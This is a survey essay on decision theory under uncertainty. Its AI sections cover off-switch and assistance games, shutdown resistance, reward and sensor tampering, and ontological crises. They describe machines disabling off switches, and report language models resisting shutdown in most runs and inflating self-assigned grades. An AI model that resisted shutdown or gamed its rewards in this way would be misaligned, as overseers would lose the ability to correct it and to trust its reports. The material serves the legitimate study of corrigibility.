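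Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between the best and worst options in each choice. When there are only two options, this means Red should follow whichever theory he finds more probable, however much is at stake on the other one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord suggest instead giving every theory's values the same variance across all possible options. That avoids recalibrating the theories for every choice, but it requires weighting infinitely many possible options, and there may be no principled way to do that. Some theories only rank acts, with no measure of how much better one is than another. Some philosophers propose treating these theories as voters, with each vote weighted by the agent's credence in the theory.

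Riedener thinks comparisons are generally possible, though some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable. If so, Red may sometimes only be able to rule out options that do badly under every reasonable comparison.

Red also faces a regress, because he may be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow his favourite theory, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Sepielli answers that it may still be more rational to take some of one's uncertainty into account than none of it. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the different rules eventually agree on the best option as one moves up the levels of uncertainty.

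### The case for ignoring moral uncertainty

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that moral uncertainty changes what a person ought to do. On their view, often called normative externalism, Red ought to follow the true moral theory whatever he believes about morality, though what the theory requires of him depends on his beliefs about ordinary facts. Jackson's account has the same structure.

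Weatherson argues that someone who hedges between moral theories acts from a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He considers this a kind of fetishism, since a good person cares about things like pain and fairness rather than rightness as such. Jackson similarly said that Jill should care about her patient's health, not about maximising expected utility.

Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse them, and she thinks it doesn't. Ben, the driver who gives little weight to other people's lives, seems no less at fault for sincerely believing that they matter little. Hedden argues that any rule for hedging would have to compare values across theories, which he thinks can't be done.

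The first argument seems weaker when applied to Red. If he asks how to weigh the animal's pain against Blue's, he shows concern for both. Harman's argument is stronger, but an agent can be at fault for her moral beliefs and still respond sensibly to them. Defenders of hedging add that a person deserves some credit for doing what she believes to be right, even if her belief is mistaken.

Abelard Podgorski argues against externalism using cases in which moral and factual beliefs are connected. Suppose Red must choose between relieving Blue's pain and relieving a dog's. A friend he trusts completely tells him that either the dog's pain is mild or animal pain doesn't matter, but not both. Red thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Relieving Blue is worth 3. If animal pain matters, relieving the dog is worth 2 if its pain is mild and 20 if it is severe. If animal pain doesn't matter, relieving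 the dog is worth nothing. Red can therefore be certain that helping Blue is better, by 3 to 2 or by 3 to 0.

Suppose that animal pain does matter. If we take the values from this true theory and only the factual credences from Red, helping the dog scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. By this standard, he ought to help the dog, although he knows that helping it is the worse act. An externalist could avoid this by using the credences Red has on the supposition that animal pain matters, since on that supposition he is sure that the dog's pain is mild. But Red's beliefs about how morality and the facts are connected would then affect what he ought to do.

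Externalism is satisfactory as an account of which values are correct, but less so as advice, because Red has to act before he finds out which theory is true.

### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

An agent with credences about value could perhaps do without separate desires. On this proposal, wanting something is simply believing that it would be good. Followers of David Hume deny that beliefs can motivate us without a desire. In 1988, David Lewis argued that the proposal, which he called desire as belief, is inconsistent with the standard theory of how rational agents revise their credences.

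Take the proposition A, that the town will build a new road, and the proposition G, that building it would be good. Let D(A) be how strongly a rational agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be her credence. Lewis's argument then runs as follows:

1. Desire as belief: D(A) = C(G).
2. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how strongly she desires it, so D(A) after learning A equals D(A) before.
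3. After learning A, her credence in G is C(G given A), and by the first premise this equals her new desire for A.
4. Therefore C(G) = C(G given A).

The last line means that A and G are probabilistically independent. This has to hold for every credence function the agent might come to have, because desire as belief is supposed to remain true as she learns. But learning can make A and G dependent. Suppose she begins with four equally likely cases and then learns only that A or G is true, meaning that either the town will build the road or building it would be good.

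| Case | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| Road built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Road built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Road not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Road not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **C(G)** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **C(G given A)** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

She initially treated A and G as independent, then revised her credences correctly. Her credence that the road would be good is now 2/3, but only 1/2 given that the town builds it. If she satisfied both of Lewis's premises before the revision, she can't satisfy both after it.

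Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject the second premise, that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news, while learning that you won't would be devastating. Suppose that at a credence of 0.5 the good news is worth 1 and the bad news −1. If your credence in surviving rises to 0.9, the good news is worth only 0.2 and the bad news −1.8. The gap between them is still 2, and the average, weighted by your credences, is still 0. Once you are certain of surviving, the good news is worth nothing. The premise is therefore generally false, and Lewis's argument fails.

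Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the ranking of possible worlds from worse to better need not change when a town becomes more likely to build a road. The numbers assigned to those worlds do change, because they measure how far each world is above or below what the agent expects. This is why the road becomes less good as the town becomes more likely to build it.

They nevertheless think that the simple form of desire as belief is false. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have both fallen overboard. Your credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.95, so your desire to save her is also 0.95. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, or about 1.9, but no credence can be greater than 1. The thesis fails because it allows only two levels of goodness, good and not good.

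John Broome's alternative, desire as expectation, allows many levels. It makes the strength of a desire equal to the expected goodness of the world given that the desire is fulfilled:

D(A) = Σ i × C(the world is good to degree i, given A), summed over every degree i

Saving both friends can now be twice as desirable as saving one, because it would probably improve the world twice as much. The formula also fits Jackson's account well. If Jill's desires matched the expected goodness of her options, she would prefer the safe drug for the same reason Jackson says she ought to prescribe it.

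Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit reply to Lewis in another way. They suggest that "good" is like "here": what it picks out depends partly on the person using it, including her state of mind. The sentence "the road would be good" may then express a different proposition after the agent learns something, whereas Lewis's argument requires it to express the same one throughout. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this version still has only two levels of goodness, but they borrow the idea. Learning A doesn't change any credence given A, so Broome's formula would otherwise bring invariance back. To prevent this, they let "good to degree i" pick out different worlds as the agent learns. This is compatible with thinking that the ranking of worlds is fixed, but hard to accept for someone who thinks that degrees of goodness are fixed facts too.

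### Machines that don't know what people want

Designers of artificial agents face a version of Red's problem, since they can't write down everything that people care about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building uncertainty about human preferences into the machine. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) list his three principles in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

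The formal model is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the machine infers it from what the human does. This keeps Jackson's division between the ranking of outcomes and the agent's credences, except that the ranking comes from a person and the machine also has credences about the ranking.

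*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a machine would let a human switch it off. Many goals seem to give a machine a reason to resist, since, in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The machine in the game can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the act and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

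Suppose the act is worth either +10 or −15 to the human, and the machine thinks the two equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5. If the machine defers to a human who knows the value of the act, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −15. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it is the best option.

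Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the machine information, and free information doesn't hurt an agent that maximises expected utility.

Humans make mistakes, however. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

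0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−15) = 5 − 12.5e

This is more than the 0 from switching off only if e is below 0.4. If a human decides by tossing a coin, her decisions carry no information about the act, so e is 0.5 and deferring to her is worth −1.25. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and kinds of human, but according to Benavoli and colleagues, its irrational human always chooses the worse option, which they consider unrealistic. For such a human, e would be 1 and deferring would be worth −7.5.

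A more plausible assumption is that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. In one version of the game, she allows an act of value u with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more random. If β is 5, she allows the good act about 88 per cent of the time and the bad one about 5 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth about 4.05.

The example also leaves out the problem of comparing reward scales across hypotheses. The act is worth +10 under one hypothesis about the human's reward function and −15 under the other. Multiplying all the rewards under the first hypothesis by ten would not change the human's behaviour if she never made mistakes, but the act would now be worth +100 or −15. Acting at once would then have an expected value of 42.5, and deferring would be better only if e was below about 0.13. The designers have to choose the scales, and their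 choice affects whether the machine defers.

### Does deference fade as the machine learns?

As the machine becomes more confident that the act is good, it gains less from asking.

| Machine's credence that the act is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
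| 0.999 | 9.975 | 9.99 | 0.15% |

A machine that is certain about what is valuable will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool knows well enough what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how a small chance of error can make a machine better off acting without asking. A machine called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, there is a 90 per cent chance she will say yes, and the booking will then be worth 45 on average, so asking first is worth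 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is wrong, because she is lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad line, Rob does better by booking without asking. This is because Rob has to obey her answer. Asking couldn't hurt Rob if it were free to choose afterwards, but it might then book the hotel even if she said no.

The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* presents a more general objection. Suppose three goals are possible, and an outcome that is excellent for one is useless for the others. If a machine pursues one goal, it scores 10 if it is right and 0 otherwise, about 3.3 on average. Humans know the true goal but are less capable, so they would score 6 if the machine let them switch it off. If these were its only options, it would let them. But it can also stay on, study the humans until it knows which goal is correct,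 and then score 10, or perhaps 9 because of the delay. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limitation. In their game, the off switch is the machine's only source of information about what the human wants. If the machine had other sources, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn from them what the human wants, and then decide.

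Whether this is a problem depends on what the machine learns. If it has discovered the true goal, its refusal gets humans 9 instead of 6, and they lose only control, which they may value for its own sake. Supporters of assistance games can say that deference should fade in that case. The objection is serious when the machine becomes confident of the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because it is unsure which colour that is, it may ask us about colour, but it won't ask whether we want paperclips.

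### When the true values are missing

A machine can learn only about possibilities to which it gives some credence. Suppose it considers two reward functions, which value a certain act at +10 and +5, when the true value is −15. Nothing the human does can persuade the machine that the act is bad, because evidence can only shift its credence between +10 and +5. If she reaches for the off switch, it concludes that she is making a mistake. With equal credences, it values acting at once at 7.5 and deferring to her at 7.5 × (1 − e), which is lower whenever her error rate, e, is above zero.

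Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs scenarios of this kind, in which an error in the programmers' set of reward functions removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth adds that this undermines the original reason for making the machine uncertain, which was to avoid having to specify the correct reward function. Designers now have to specify a good enough prior (the credences the machine starts with), which may be just as hard.

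One response is to include many more possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that provided effective help in the computer game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so assistance games needn't be tiny. But a goal in Minecraft is much easier to specify than what people want from their lives, so the result is better evidence that a machine can compute with a large set of goals than that the set will contain the right one. Another response is to make the machine less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

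A machine with the correct values may still not defer to a rational human if it knows things that she doesn't. Suppose the machine can see that an act is worth +10, but the human's evidence suggests that it is harmful. She would switch the machine off if it deferred to her, so it serves her better by acting without deferring. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) prove that machines assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. Letting the two exchange limited information never makes them worse off on average, but it can make the machine defer less.

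### Does deference have to come from uncertainty?

Carey recommends looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the command lexical priority. The machine first compares options by whether they respect a shutdown instruction and uses task performance only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No benefit from the task, however large, can then justify evading shutdown. This rules out scoring each outcome with a single utility number, because on an ordinary scale a large enough benefit could always outweigh disobedience. A drawback is that when outcomes are uncertain, lexical priority taken literally would have the machine sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce the probability of disobedience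 from one in a billion to one in two billion.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests considering preferences that depend on a request. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than drop it, but it prefers to drop it if he asks. A machine could similarly prefer finishing a task to stopping, unless someone asks it to stop. It needn't be uncertain about the value of the task. Thorstad also argues that existing solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and that nobody has yet shown that machines would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most, where continuing would cause a catastrophe.

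The experiments he reviews involve language models, which are not built as players of an assistance game. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated resistance in the three leading models they tested. A model that was unsure what its users wanted might well behave like this, but so might one that simply follows the clearest instruction it has received.

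*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat human override as undesirable if it regards its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. The paper grants that this argument doesn't apply to an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly regards humans as the source of that goal. Developers might also train a system to defer whether or not it is uncertain. The worry then remains only if the training fails to generalise to new situations, a problem that affects every other trained goal.

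## How can a goal be stated so that an agent cannot meet it by changing its beliefs?

A designer usually wants the world to be a certain way, for instance a room to be clean. But an agent can check its plans only against what its sensors show or what it infers from them, so it may satisfy a badly stated goal while the room stays dirty.

Suppose a cleaning robot judges a room by its camera. It has ten minutes, and cleaning the room takes four. It also has two shortcuts that take one minute each. It can tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens or rewrite its scoring program to give full marks for anything.

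### Three ways to state the goal

The simplest goal awards one point for every minute in which the camera shows a clean floor. A robot that cleans the room earns 6 points, one for each minute after it finishes, while a robot that covers the lens earns 9. Under this goal, covering the lens is the better plan even if the robot knows the room is dirty.

The designer can instead attach value to the state of the room, which the robot has to infer. Each minute is worth the robot's credence that the room is clean. The robot remembers taping the photograph over the lens, so it does not treat the photograph as evidence about the floor. Its credence stays at 0, so covering the lens earns nothing. But rewriting the scoring program still earns 9 points if the robot maximises whatever scores it will receive.

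The designer can remove that incentive by making the robot judge plans with its present utility function. The robot predicts that the new program would leave it with no reason to clean, so the room would stay dirty. Its present function gives that future 0 points. This rule alone doesn't protect the lens, though. If the present function scores camera images, it still gives a future full of photographs 9 points.

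| What the robot maximises | Clean the room | Cover the lens | Rewrite the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it will receive for camera images | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Scores it will receive for the inferred state of the room | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Its present function, applied to future camera images | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Its present function, applied to the inferred state of the room | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only a robot that applies its present function to the inferred state of the room gains nothing from either shortcut.

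### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a general version of the covered lens. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary act and a program for the box to run. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

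A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that in a world with the box, the agent would average a reward of 0.6 per step without using it, and let p be the agent's credence that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p), since the agent can't get more than 1 per step in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better when p exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for its credence to rise that high.

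An agent whose goal is to see certain observations will use the box to produce them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself. But curiosity isn't a good substitute for the intended goal, since a knowledge-seeking robot might inspect the whole room without cleaning it.

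The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, such an agent may behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Such a robot would ignore the dirt but have good reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them, and they assume that the agent fully controls its inputs.

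### Valuing the inferred world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

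In simplified notation, the utility of a history of actions and observations is:

u(history) = Σ P(state given history) × value(state)

Jackson separates values from credences. For example, if a clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, a robot with a credence of 0.9 that the room is clean assigns the situation a utility of 0.9.

Covering the lens also deprives the robot of information it needs. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position of a switch it can observe. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the switch can be sure of three steps in four and has to guess the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, while an agent that has blinded itself averages 0.5. The incentive to keep watching depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic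 world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would neither gain nor lose by covering its lens.

Hibbard also proves that an agent won't replace its present utility function if it uses that function to judge changes to itself. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. *The Veto Variable* cites a similar 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that an agent may modify itself harmfully if it instead values the scores of its future self.

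Hibbard supports his case against self-delusion with two small examples and gives no general proof. His method also requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "the floor of this room" may match nothing in the model, or it may match the wrong thing. If the robot's model doesn't distinguish the floor from the photograph of it, the robot will tape up the photograph and conclude that the room is clean. A short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that a wrong model also causes much simpler disasters. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

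### Tampering and correction

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the two shortcuts as separate problems. Rewriting the scoring program is tampering with the reward function, and covering the lens is tampering with its input. The paper uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Having the agent judge the future by its present reward function removes the direct arrows from future reward functions to the rewards it is maximising.

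This works only under certain assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read it, the agent might change it to look more cooperative. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed later. If the agent plans around changes to its reward function, that function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

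Even then, the rule protects bad reward functions as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that reverse these rewards.

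| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans around future changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it will never change | Lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds |
| Treats the correction as evidence about what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

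An agent that plans as if its function will never change has no reason to resist correction, but also no reason to protect a good function from accidents. An agent that treats corrections as evidence can prepare for them. But like the machines in assistance games, it may dismiss a valid correction if its designer's assumptions about the user are wrong. It might also interrogate the user forcefully to learn the goal sooner.

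Everitt and colleagues also consider agents whose rewards depend on their beliefs. Suppose the cleaning robot could delete its memory of covering the lens. It would then see the photograph and believe that the room was clean. This plan would work if the robot's goal were to hold that belief later. But if the robot evaluates the plan with its present model, which accounts for the covered lens and the deletion, it predicts a dirty room, so the plan doesn't help. The robot can still update its beliefs as evidence comes in, but it can't count planning to deceive itself as success. This solution requires a reward function that can correctly determine from the robot's beliefs whether the room is clean.

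### What happens when agents are trained

These results concern what an agent would gain by tampering. A trained agent may fail to find the most rewarding behaviour, so it might tamper even when it has no incentive to.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in a game in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was rewarded for finishing and for relieving three artificial needs (to see new views, pick up objects and open doors). Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The relief reward at each step was the fall in the sum of the squared needs, which began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the agent could never earn more than 0.75 in total from relief. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

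Agents with the reset action learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 training runs, while agents without it did so in 71 of 80. Yet an agent could earn more by pressing reset once or twice and also reaching the goal than by giving up on the task. Doing both could earn it at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts.

| Training signal, in one of the settings | Runs that solved the game |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 11 of 20 |
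| With reward for relieving needs | 20 of 20 |
| With reward for relieving needs and a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than chance, so it would be too simple to say that they learned to tamper. Easy relief seems to have kept them from learning the task. A designer who checked only the optimal policy would have missed this.

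Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to answer a question and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. When a model's grade was its reward, it could maximise that reward by grading every answer 1. On a summarising task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. When the reward came from an external measure of accuracy instead, the model's accuracy reached about 0.20.

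Some of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Grades on the summarising task exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they determined it. The experiment doesn't show that the models came to believe their grades, because they may only have learned which number to write.

The experiment closest to the covered lens is a gardening game in which an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, averaged 13.26 points for how the tomatoes looked and 3.41 for how many it had actually watered. But the model had not been told the goal, so this gap is weak evidence that it was trying to falsify its own sensor readings.

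### When learning replaces the concepts in the goal

A goal stated in terms of the agent's model can also fail because the model improves. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a room is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still treats the first number as the credence that the room is clean, it will now reward the agent for believing that the room is dirty.

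Renumbering is easy to repair if someone notices it. A harder problem arises when the new model no longer contains the concept used in the goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes. An agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to apply its goal.

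De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by those probabilities. A program finds the translation by searching for mappings in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible.

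He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The best translation from ten runs of the search gives the sensible answer, but the method can give more doubtful answers for a different goal.

| New position | Corresponds to old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third position of four |
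|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method matches states by their role in prediction and has no information about why the designer chose the goal. If the designer had wanted the agent to stand in the third position because there was a socket there, the translation would still send it to the fourth, wherever the socket was. Suppose also that the cleaning robot learns about bacteria. If bacteria make no difference to anything its old model predicted, a floor that looks clean but carries bacteria will still count as clean, although its owner may disagree. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and is too slow for large ones.

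### Value over events instead of complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, suggests that the problem comes from defining utility over complete worlds. On the view he rejects, a world is a full physical description of the universe, and a utility function is a procedure that computes a number from any such description. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to work out how much beauty there is from a description of the quarks.

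Demski proposes assigning values directly to events, meaning any propositions the agent can think about. "The room is clean" can then have a value even if the agent does not know what the room is ultimately made of. The theory need not include complete worlds. Its main requirement, from axioms by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, is that the value of an event equals the average value of the cases that make it up, weighted by the agent's credences.

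He also argues that this allows preferences that a computable function of worlds can't express. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a complete history to find the day of the press will never finish if the agent never presses the button. An agent that values events needs only a credence that it will eventually press the button. Suppose its initial credence is 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, leaving 1/2 for never. Its situation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, its credence that it will ever press falls to 1/3, and the value falls to about −3.3. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so it should press.

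Demski admits that in more complicated cases, where delay brings some benefit, an agent could put off pressing forever while still believing that it will press eventually. Its expected utility would stay high because of this mistaken belief about what it will do.

A reviewer commenting below Demski's article agrees that the problem of ontology is real but says that his framework offers "only some hint of a solution at best". The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions or how observations should change the values of those propositions. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute, and thinks other theories can handle changing concepts without giving up utility functions.

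The cleaning robot shows why the objection about ontology matters. Suppose it values a clean room at 9, then learns about bacteria and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a clean-looking room is free of them. It could value a room without bacteria at 10 and one with them at 5, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. It could also value both at 9, or even the room with bacteria at 13 and the one without at 8. All three assignments satisfy the averaging rule, so the robot needs other information about what its owner meant by "clean".

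## Can values and credences be told apart from an agent's choices?

Clara and Dan are donors who fund the same research programme. Clara thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of saving 10 billion lives. Dan puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but he thinks success would be worth 100 trillion lives, because he counts many future generations that Clara leaves out. Both therefore value the programme at 1 billion lives, and if they choose between causes on that basis, they make the same donations.

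Nobody could tell from their donations that Clara and Dan disagree, but the disagreement matters as soon as they learn more. If both come to accept that the chance is 1 per cent, the programme's value falls to 100 million lives for Clara and rises to 1 trillion for Dan. As in the apple and banana example, nobody can correct Clara and Dan's beliefs without first separating them from their values.

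A bet could separate them. Clara ought to pay up to £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if the research succeeds, and Dan no more than a tenth of a penny, assuming that £100 is worth as much to each of them if the research succeeds as if it fails. Without that assumption, even a complete record of someone's preferences between bets may not settle what they believe.

### When the value of money depends on what happens

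*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that Robert Aumann sketched in his correspondence with Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances before she decides. A decision theorist tries to find out his opinion by offering him bets.

Suppose Mr Smith is indifferent between getting a pound if his wife dies and getting a pound if she lives. He may think her chances are even and value money equally in both cases, or he may think she will probably die and care much less about money if she does.

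| Interpretation | Credence that she lives / dies | Value of a pound if she lives / dies | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Poor chances | 0.2 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The expected utility of a bet depends only on the products in the last column, so every bet has the same expected utility under both interpretations. We could choose any other credences between 0 and 1 and find multipliers that give the same products. In the second row, the value of a pound to Mr Smith varies with the state of the world, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility.

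Savage avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Two of his axioms make up part of this assumption. State Neutrality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires that learning which state is actual doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. The other, P4, requires that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event the agent prefers to bet on.

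Baccelli describes versions of Mr Smith who violate these axioms. One would become more cautious if his wife died, so £x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. His credence in each is 0.5. Suppose he can choose between a ticket that pays if she dies and a ticket that pays if she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up, so that the second ticket has a 0.1 probability of paying. With a prize of £100, the first ticket is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 0.9. His preference reverses when the prize changes, which violates P4, so his bets don't consistently show which event he thinks more likely. Another Mr Smith would give up worldly goods if his wife died and would then rather not have the money, which violates State Neutrality. He prefers a ticket that can never pay to one that pays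 if she dies, as if he thought her death less likely than something impossible.

The Mr Smith in the table satisfies both axioms, because he always wants more money and his bets don't change with the stakes. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms don't imply that utility is the same in every state, and that infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. Savage's theorem singles out one of them only by assuming that utility is the same in every state. If Mr Smith's real credence in his wife's survival is 0.2, the theorem gives 0.5, and if she relies on that figure, she might agree to an operation that he thinks will probably kill her.

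One remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, as in the bathing suit example. For Mr Smith, the outcomes would be "£10 with my wife alive" and "£10 with my wife dead". But Savage's theory requires him to have preferences among all acts that assign any outcome to any state, including one that gives him "£10 with my wife alive" in the state in which she has died. It is hard to see how he could rank such an act.

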